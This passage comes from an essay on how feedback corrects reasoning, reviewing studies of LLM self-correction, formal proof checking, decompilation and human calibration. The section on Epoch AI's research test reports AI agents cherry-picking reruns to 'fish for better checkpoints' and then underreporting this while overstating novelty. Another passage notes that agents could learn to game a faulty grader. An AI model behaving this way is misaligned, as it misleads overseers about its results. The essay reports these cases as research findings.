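Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original problem. This takes much less work than reading the proof, but people do find mistakes in such statements. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan wrote in a Lean community chat (2026) that an earlier formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem was "poorly done, mostly AI generated". Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a collection of formal statements that come with tests. Some tests confirm that a statement is equivalent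 to an accepted version, and others show what is wrong with a faulty wording.

A proof can also pass because its author has quietly changed the theorem or assumed an extra axiom, problems that members of the Lean community have discussed. One remedy is to put the intended theorem in a separate file and use the program Comparator to check that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's collection of Lean files, includes instructions for doing this. It identifies its two Navier–Stokes theorems as alternatives C and D in the official description of the prize problem.

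Nor does a Lean proof show that the version written for human readers is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted the new proof because the claim was true, but the original argument was still wrong.

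Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean files. At one point the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in Lean needs five. Another estimate is stated and proved differently in Lean. They accept that Lean has established the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs human referees. This matters to anyone who wants to understand the argument or reuse one of its intermediate steps.

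They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because ordinary mathematical language can be ambiguous in ways that are arbitrarily hard to resolve. The proof concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't establish how often a model will mistranslate a typical paper.

### Rebuilding the source code of games

A finished video game consists mostly of machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor runs. Decompilation reconstructs source code that a programmer can read and change. Hobbyists decompile old games to repair them or move them to new devices.

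In the strictest form of reconstructing a game's source code, the reconstruction must compile to the same machine code as the original game. A program compiles it, using the original developers' compiler if possible, and compares the two versions instruction by instruction. If the original adds 13 at some point and the reconstruction adds 12, the comparison shows the error and where it is. An agent can then revise that part and try again, thousands of times if necessary, without asking a person whether it is getting closer.

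*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a description of decompilation as historically "a brutally difficult, time consuming task", and reports that AI now does it easily. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, one of the largest sites for such projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had "broken the community aspect" of the hobby. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that other communities have given up too. The closures are only indirect evidence of how well the models perform, but people probably wouldn't abandon the work if the models usually failed.

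A perfect match guarantees that the new source produces the same program as the original, but not that it is easy to understand, because machine code normally contains no comments and few of the names programmers chose. A variable once named `trees_planted` might come back as `var_3`, or with a plausible but wrong name, and the comparison would not detect the difference.

### Learning from the message or just trying again

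The models may achieve these successes simply by making many attempts until a correct one passes a reliable check, while learning little from the error messages.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this by giving GPT-4 100 Game of 24 puzzles and 100 problems of each of three other kinds:

- Graph coloring asks for a color for each point in a network, so that no two connected points have the same color.
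- Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as Blocksworld but uses unrelated words, so that a move might be called "succumb".

A program that made no errors checked every answer. In some runs, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The feedback was either a statement only that the answer was wrong, a description of the first error, or a list of all the errors. In other runs, GPT-4 received only the original problem each time, until an answer passed or it ran out of attempts.

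| | One attempt | "Wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the four tasks, details about the errors made little difference, and 25 fresh attempts did at least as well as any kind of feedback. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker.

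The checker was essential. When the program took the most common of 15 answers instead of a checked one, GPT-4 solved only 6% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 14% of the coloring problems. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it solved 3% and 2%, respectively. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings.

More attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, because a filter can't select an answer that the model never produces. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving each Game of 24 puzzle, 15 independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% of them. It solved 28%, probably because it had almost no chance of solving many of the puzzles.

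Blocksworld is an important exception. GPT-4 solved 87% of these problems when told its first error, compared with 60% when told only that it was wrong and 72% with 25 fresh attempts. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large with 100 problems. The content of the message clearly helped here, although Stechly and colleagues play down the differences between kinds of feedback. A message that a block can't move because another is on top of it identifies the move to fix. The same kind of message didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 couldn't interpret an error involving "succumb".

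Gou and colleagues also found that feedback from a tool can help more than repeated attempts. They compared revising an answer using search results with picking the best of several new answers written without search, and used the correct answers to guide both methods. Revision scored higher by an average of 4.5 points for one model and 3.3 for the other. Search results contain facts that the model may lack, so feedback had a good chance of beating repeated attempts on this task. Even so, for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, picking the best new answer scored slightly higher, at 82.0% against 80.9%.

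Messages therefore seem to help most when they contain something the model doesn't know and can use, like the comma in the file of tree counts. Without the error message, a model making fresh attempts might eventually remove the commas, but only by luck. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't look like the result of independent guesses either, because the agents exchanged millions of messages and built on one another's partial results.

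A check that only filters answers still corrects what the user receives, but the correction lasts only if developers train a model on it. In 2022, Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM to imitate 3,000 of PaLM's ReAct attempts that had reached the right answer. ReAct had been the worst of four methods for the smaller models on HotpotQA, and after this training it was the best.

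## When models receive correct feedback and stay wrong

GPT-4 failed most of Stechly and colleagues' Game of 24 puzzles even with 15 rounds of feedback from an error-free checker. The feedback could identify what was wrong but not how to find a solution, so more helpful feedback might have worked better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction*, using hints from a model that had the correct answer.

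### Ten rounds of hints

In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses 2 more on Wednesday. A model works out that 58 − 23 = 35, but then takes the 2 away from 58 instead of 35 and answers 56. A second model points out the mistake without giving the answer, and the first model tries again and gets 33.

Each model had up to ten retries and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback:

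1. The model learned only that its answer was wrong.
2. The model saw the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal it, and tried again with only the hint.
3. GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer and wrote the hint.

For some tests, the hint writer also saw a full worked solution. Only wrong answers led to a retry, so the scores could rise but never fall.

Better feedback helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME problems with hints from GPT-4.1 mini, but only about 47% when it was told just that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it scored 96.5% with the hints and 85.9% without them. The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because a model that ruled out each wrong answer it gave would get any four-option question right by its fourth attempt. On similar multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

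Even with the best hints, every model scored below its target, the score it would have reached if it had used all the feedback correctly. The best models ended 15% to 25% below their targets on AIME and 3% to 8% below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The AIME gap is a rough estimate because the test has only 30 problems, and the gap amounts to about five to seven of them.

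Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, still got wrong after ten rounds. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers 96% of the time on a sample.

| Test | Clear hint, but still wrong | Faulty hint | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME | 100% | 0% | 0% |

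Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call the first category feedback resistance, but the category doesn't distinguish a model that ignored a hint from one that understood it but couldn't do the rest of the problem. After the golf-ball hint, the model only has to do one easy subtraction, while after a hint about one step of an AIME problem, it may still have most of the work to do.

Their multiplication tests suggest that a model's ability affects whether it can correct its errors. Both versions of Claude came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication. When the problems followed the rules of base 16, in which 5 × 4 is written as 14, no model got above 20%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a severe failure to use feedback, but the models may have been unable to do such long calculations in an unfamiliar number system.

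### Why the hints failed

The researchers ruled out several explanations for this resistance. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to hints about well-known people and things than to hints about obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models were hardly more likely to resist feedback on problems with more reasoning steps. Different models mostly got stuck on different questions, so a few unusually hard questions can't explain the resistance. Giving the feedback in a conversation rather than a single prompt also made little difference.

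When asked whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, and they said just as often that they would update their view of the problem. A reply like "You're right, I see my mistake" is therefore not evidence that the next answer will be better.

Confidence did predict resistance. To measure it, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer 50 times after a hint and grouped the responses by final answer. If pᵢ is the probability of group i, the uncertainty is

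H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is 0 if all 50 answers agree and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if they split evenly between two answers. Models corrected almost none of their errors when H was close to 0 and 40% to 80% of them when it was high.

This explanation is weaker than it sounds because the researchers measured confidence after the hint. If a model repeated the same wrong answer 50 times, that repetition would make it count as both confident and resistant.

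In each round, the two Llama 4 models wrote 25 answers, and a program prevented repetition by discarding any that had already proved wrong. Scores rose somewhat but stayed below the targets, so repetition was only part of the problem.

### When the feedback specifies the fix

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which a program can report every fault exactly. For example, a model has to write a paragraph of exactly 100 words that includes the word "harvest". If the draft has 104 words and no "harvest", the program reports both faults and tells the model to delete four words. The model can revise its draft up to eight times and succeeds if any draft meets every requirement.

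They gave 19 models 480 tasks of each of three kinds. The first kind required an exact length and certain words or phrases. The second required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. The third combined a number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
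| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than several much larger or newer ones. It wrote better first drafts and was also better at revising. It successfully revised 84.6% of Qwen3 14B's drafts to an exact length, while Qwen3 14B succeeded with 15.8% of the same drafts.

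Some models rarely made the requested edit. When the program asked Qwen3 30B to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20, its typical change in length was zero. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too many words and added too few.

Depending on the kind of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs also contained an exact copy of a draft that the program had already rejected. About half or more ended with three identical drafts in a row. On the exact-length tasks, repetition in the first four revisions strongly predicted that the next four would fail too, even after the researchers accounted for how far the draft was from meeting the requirements.

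Earlier drafts in the context might cause this repetition, much as earlier replies seem to mislead models in conversation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting everything from the context except the task, the latest draft and the feedback on it. They used exact-length tasks on which two small models were already repeating themselves.

| Model | Increase in new drafts at the next step | Final success with history | Final success without history |
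|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 points | 10.9% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the history usually stopped the repetition, but most runs still failed. The old drafts were part of the problem, but these models also had trouble turning a correct instruction into the right edit. With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more common.

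### Whether the problem is disappearing

The best models have almost solved this kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 3 times in 1,440. This success rate doesn't measure how well the model uses feedback, because it includes first drafts that passed without any. The feedback also contains most of the solution, since a model told to delete four words only has to choose which ones.

Harder problems are a better test, but the 2025 experiment can't show whether current models stay wrong after correct feedback, because the strongest model it tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Golikov and colleagues' results suggest that the best newer models make so few errors on the same AIME problems that hints would have little to correct. A good test now would need problems that the best models fail and hints from someone who can solve them. The best models no longer seem to stay wrong after correct feedback on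 simple text constraints, but they may still do so when they have to do difficult work after receiving the correction.

### False lessons from failure

An agent that learns only that it failed has to work out why. In Reflexion, the agent writes an explanation of each failure and reads its past explanations before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied cases where these explanations seemed false. They call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for a sincere but false account that fills a gap.

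One analysis covers old logs of GPT-3.5 attempting 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. GPT-3.5 needed at least one explanation on 50 of the tasks. On 16 of these, at least half of the explanations after the first were near copies of earlier ones. One task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 explanations for this task were about a tomato and a microwave, although GPT-3.5 received the correct instructions before every attempt. None of the 121 explanations for the 16 tasks named the right object.

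Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks without memory of earlier attempts. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts now took one each, which is good evidence that the stored explanations had done harm. The agent did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts, so the experiment showed that memory was harmful in only 2 of the 16 tasks.

The figures for the original runs are also inconsistent. The paper lists how many attempts each of the 16 tasks took to solve, and 12 of the numbers are below ten, yet it also reports that the agent solved none of the tasks within ten attempts. If the individual numbers are right, the agent with false memories solved tasks that the agent without memories could not. It's hard to see how it could have done this while looking for the wrong object. The researchers may have matched some of the old logs with the wrong tasks, in which case fewer of the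 121 explanations were false.

The newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its explanations, but it solved only 2 of the 16 tasks. It made different mistakes, such as writing a plan where the simulation required a command.

Dixit and colleagues blame pass-or-fail feedback for the agent getting stuck. By their count, it got stuck on 4 of 23 programming problems (17%), where unit tests identified the failing case. With only pass-or-fail feedback, it got stuck on 16 of 50 household tasks (32%) and 55 of 67 tasks in a simulated online shop (82%). But shopping and programming also differ in difficulty and other ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

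In a better comparison, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the feedback. They wrote a program that found failed actions in the log, such as trying to put a mug in a coffee machine, and listed them for the agent. The share of explanations that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, though the new prompt also repeated the task, which could account for much of the increase. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 when it had no memory. More specific feedback seems to have produced more accurate explanations, but it rarely helped the agent finish the task.

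### Accepting bad information

A model that accepted every correction would also accept false ones. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how eight current models handle misleading information. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each model did every task twice, once normally and once after the researchers changed something.

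They measured accuracy, which requires a correct final answer and a valid solution, and progress, which is the share of steps that produce what the next step needs. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| What the researchers changed | Examples | Accuracy lost | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of the problem | Different units, a missing condition | 9.43 | 2.16 |
| The evidence | A false premise, altered data | 21.73 | 1.23 |
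| The reasoning | An unsuitable method, a correlation treated as a cause | 50.69 | 22.81 |
| The conclusion | Pressure from a supposed authority | 31.51 | 17.45 |

When the evidence was corrupted, the agents reached far fewer valid answers but completed their steps almost as smoothly as before, so someone watching them would have little reason to suspect a problem. A better score on the normal tasks did not guarantee robustness. GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on them and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1%, but a false premise lowered GPT-5.6's score by 31.1 points and Claude's by only 16.9.

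Some of these losses may not reflect errors by the agents. Suppose someone changes the 12 trees in Mark's yard to 15 before the agent sees the problem. The agent answers 28, which is correct for the problem it received, but the benchmark's answer is still 25. Altered data lowered accuracy by 34 to 53 points, and an agent can detect the change only if the new number conflicts with other information it has. The results for misleading reasoning are stronger evidence of a weakness, since an agent can often recognize an unsuitable method from the problem itself.

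### Real experiments and overstated results

Agents can also get accurate results but report them misleadingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organization Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. The models could run training experiments and measure the results, so they had plenty of external feedback.

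GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective, even when every measurement is genuine. If the method's true score is 50 and its results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average.

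The models' own reasoning showed that they knew this. Claude described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention any. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused, but more accurate measurements wouldn't have fixed either problem.

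Knowing about SDPO helped newer models but wasn't enough to solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly recreating the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to recreate it and gave up after several bad results. A bad result can come from a wrong idea or from a mistake in the program that implements it, so an accurate measurement can still lead a researcher to abandon a good idea.

The test covered only one invention, so its percentages may not apply to AI research in general. But agents' reports need checking outside this test too. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that the researchers examined 135 AI-generated papers in all.

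### What useful feedback needs

Feedback has to be accurate, and automatic grading can fail without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a test of airline customer service in which a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below a specialized one on some tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, which then recorded them as failures. When Liu graded those conversations by the test's own rules, the gap disappeared. Training on the faulty scores might have taught the agent to end conversations differently without making it any better at helping customers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, are also broken.

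Feedback should also be specific enough to guide the next attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which turns the text of error messages into a much more detailed training signal than a pass or fail result. However, experiments by Stechly and colleagues suggest that detail helps only if the model can use it.

The timing of a correction matters because later work builds on earlier mistakes. When Lyu and colleagues altered data, 58% of the resulting failures took at least two more steps to appear. Of all the failures that spread beyond the step where they first appeared, 82.9% lasted until the end of the task. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether correcting the agents sooner would have helped, but in Laban and colleagues' conversations, waiting until the end to give a full correction didn't undo all the damage.

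Finally, the model has to act on the feedback, which it can't do if the software around it deletes what it has learned. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* describes this problem on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. The testing program deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The small models that kept repeating their drafts did slightly better without their history, possibly because it consisted mostly of failed drafts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's contained what it had worked out about each game.

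## How feedback corrects human reasoning

The fourth premise of the argument about feedback is that people reason reliably because feedback corrects them. Memory for facts is a good first test of this, because the feedback can simply be the right answer.

### Confident mistakes

Most theories of memory predict that someone who is sure that Toronto is the capital of Canada will be harder to correct than someone who is only guessing, because a strong wrong answer should compete with the right one. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, describe a 2001 experiment in which they expected to confirm this prediction. People answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the right answer whenever they were wrong. Later they were asked some of the questions again, wrote three possible answers to each, and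 starred the one they thought was correct.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Got it right at the retest | Still listed the old error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe reported that people were most likely to correct the errors they had been surest of, which is called the hypercorrection effect. Participants hadn't forgotten those errors, but when they remembered both the wrong answer and the right one, they nearly always chose the right one. The figures in the table come from only 23 people, because few participants made errors at all three levels of confidence.

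Familiarity is part of the explanation, because people tend to make confident errors on subjects they know something about. Someone who confidently answers "Toronto" has probably heard of Ottawa and only has to connect it with the question. But confidence still weakly predicted correction after Butterfield and Metcalfe accounted for each question's difficulty.

They think surprise explains the rest. To test this, they had students press a key whenever they heard a faint tone, which sometimes sounded while the right answer was on the screen. If a surprising correction captures attention, people should miss more tones after confident errors. To check, take pairs of errors that differ both in confidence and in whether the student heard the tone. Let C be the number of pairs in which the student heard the tone after the more confident error, and D the number in which the student heard it after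 the less confident one. Then

γ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The average was −0.22 in one experiment and −0.21 in another, so in about 60% of such pairs the missed tone followed the more confident error. Students were also more likely to remember the right answer if they had missed the tone. This supports the explanation, although an interesting question might hold someone's attention and be easier to remember for other reasons. The hypercorrection effect was smaller this time. Students corrected 73% of low-confidence errors and 82% of high-confidence errors in the first experiment, and 67% and 77% in the second.

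Those retests came only minutes after the first test. Butler, Fazio and Marsh found in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* that the advantage lasts, but people who forget the correction tend to go back to errors they were once sure of. According to *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), delaying the feedback does not weaken the effect, and trick questions do not explain it.

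Surprise can also help people learn something false. In one experiment in *Memory and truth*, some people who had answered wrongly received another wrong answer as feedback. They were more likely to remember it if they had been confident in their original answer (γ = 0.40), as were people who received true feedback (γ = 0.26). Confidence made no significant difference when people had answered correctly and then received false feedback, but the experiment was too small to show that these situations differ.

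Language models seem to do the opposite. In Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models corrected almost none of the errors they repeated most consistently. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Butterfield and Metcalfe gave people the answer, while the models received only hints that didn't include it. Remembering that Canada's capital is Ottawa takes less reasoning than using a hint to solve a competition problem.

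### Forecasting rain and diagnosing pneumonia

Feedback can also improve people's estimates of how likely they are to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. American forecasters have published such probabilities nationwide since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could estimate them reliably. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed 24,859 of these judgments from Chicago and found that the stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained.

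Doctors did much worse in a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009). According to the 1982 review, nine doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who came to a clinic with a cough. When the doctors put the chance at about 88%, fewer than 20% of those patients had pneumonia.

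Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors recognized which symptoms were more informative and seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. A doctor who estimates an 88% chance of pneumonia for patients with a 20% risk, and 40% for patients with a 5% risk, is badly calibrated but still knows whom to examine first. The blog post *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* is therefore too harsh on the doctors' judgment when it cites figures like these to explain why doctors did no better than nurses in a trial of primary care. Doctors may also lean towards diagnosing pneumonia because missing it can be fatal, whereas a forecaster who is wrong about a shower does little harm.

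Forty years later, doctors still overestimated the probability of a diagnosis. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave written cases to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The table compares the median estimates of doctors in training and fully trained doctors with the range the evidence supports.

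| Case | Evidence | In training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before any test | 25–42% | 80% | 85% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Pneumonia, after a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 60% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 60% | 50% |
| Heart disease, after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 75% | 60% |

Doctors who had finished their training had typically practiced for 11 years, compared with 18 months for trainees, but their estimates were only slightly better than the trainees' on some cases and no better on others. Written cases leave out what a doctor learns from seeing a patient, so the errors might be smaller in a clinic.

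Much of the error in the pneumonia case came from the starting estimate. A positive X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6. A doctor who starts at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2, should end at odds of 1.3 to 1, which is about 56%. A doctor who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, will end at about 10 to 1, or 91%, even after interpreting the X-ray perfectly.

Treatment may also hide the mistakes. Almost everyone in the survey would prescribe antibiotics after a positive X-ray, and 72.5% would do so after a negative one. If a patient who never had pneumonia takes the antibiotics and gets better, the doctor may think the treatment worked. By contrast, a forecaster who predicts rain finds out within a day or so whether it rained, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

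Some doctors adjust their decisions when they receive better estimates. In *Diagnosis and treatment of community acquired pneumonia*, three-quarters of doctors' first estimates were higher than a statistical model's. After learning the model's estimate, doctors moved towards less treatment or testing in 125 of 749 decisions and towards more in 26.

Training with feedback can improve calibration too, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue on theoretical grounds that forecasters who learn each result before making the next forecast can always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they can expect this only if they regard the events as independent, because otherwise one mistaken assumption could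 affect all their forecasts in the same way.

### When experience teaches the right lesson

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts with impressive intuition, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors people make when they trust theirs. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust only if it meets two conditions:

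1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues.
2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those clues.

Experienced nurses in a newborn intensive care unit had reliable signs to judge by, and enough practice and feedback to learn them. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers later worked out which signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders lack reliable signs, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In research by Philip Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Firefighters usually have both reliable signs and enough practice, but may lack relevant experience in a skyscraper with an unfamiliar kind of damage.

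Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but develops only under certain conditions. The same person can therefore be an expert at one task and not at another. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors are better at checking accounts receivable than at spotting fraud.

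People can't tell by introspection whether they have met the conditions. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He understood this, yet he remained just as confident in each new judgment.

People learn the wrong lesson in some environments. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment kind if it provides plenty of accurate feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing, poor or misleading. *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes a passage in which Hogarth contrasts a meteorologist, his example of someone in a kind environment, with a doctor in an emergency room.

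A New York hospital in the early 20th century was a striking example of a wicked environment. One of its doctors believed that the tongue revealed typhoid before other symptoms appeared, and he was famous for feeling patients' tongues and predicting who would fall ill. He was always right, because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting them. Each new case made him surer of his method, and no number of similar cases could have exposed the mistake.

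*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random variation, and differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. Hiring more people in the same way gives the manager more of the same misleading evidence.

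Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found this problem in the diagnosis of pneumonia. Doctors relied on X-rays to confirm the disease but didn't order them for everyone who had it. Suppose ten patients have pneumonia, six of them have a fever, and a doctor X-rays only patients with a fever. Every confirmed case will then include a fever, though four of the ten patients don't have one. The doctors in the study preferred symptoms that were common among their confirmed cases, even though other symptoms predicted pneumonia better.

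Bad luck can have a similar effect. A manager who tries a new process and gets a poor result may never try it again, and so never learns whether it was a good idea. Hogarth and colleagues call this the hot-stove effect. Claude Fable 5.1 may have made the same mistake in Epoch AI's experiment, when it abandoned a good training method after several bad results.

### Feedback that makes people worse

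Even accurate feedback can harm performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from experiments in which people received information about how well they were doing. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But performance got worse in over a third of the results.

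Chance would explain some of the results in which feedback did harm. The 607 results average about 39 observations each (23,663 / 607). With 39 people in two equal groups, the standard error is about 2/√39 = 0.32 standard deviations, so an experiment on feedback with a true benefit of 0.41 would show harm about 10% of the time. Smaller experiments would show harm more often, but they are unlikely to raise the share from 10% to over a third, so some kinds of feedback probably do harm.

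Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and becomes less effective as attention shifts to the self. A pupil who hears "You forgot to carry the 1" knows what to do next, but one who hears "You came 20th out of 25" may only worry. Praise can also distract. In Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback that included the correct solution worked better than average, and both praise and discouragement reduced the benefit.

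*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), a later meta-analysis of education research, covered 435 studies and found a similar average benefit of 0.48. Rewards and punishments raised performance by 0.24, while feedback that explained the task, the method and how to monitor one's own work raised it by 0.99. The results varied so much that Wisniewski and colleagues warn against treating feedback as a single intervention. Most of these studies did not compare the kinds of feedback directly, so some of the variation may come from differences between pupils and subjects.

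GPT-4 also benefited from detailed feedback on Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld puzzles. Feedback about the self can harm people's performance, but this finding is harder to apply to a model because the usual explanation involves embarrassment and motivation.

### Better choices without better understanding

Hogarth and colleagues recommend replacing wicked environments with kind ones, for instance by letting people watch a simulation run many times. In Hogarth's earlier work with Emre Soyer, people who watched such simulations gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. The Monty Hall problem shows what repeated experience can and can't teach.

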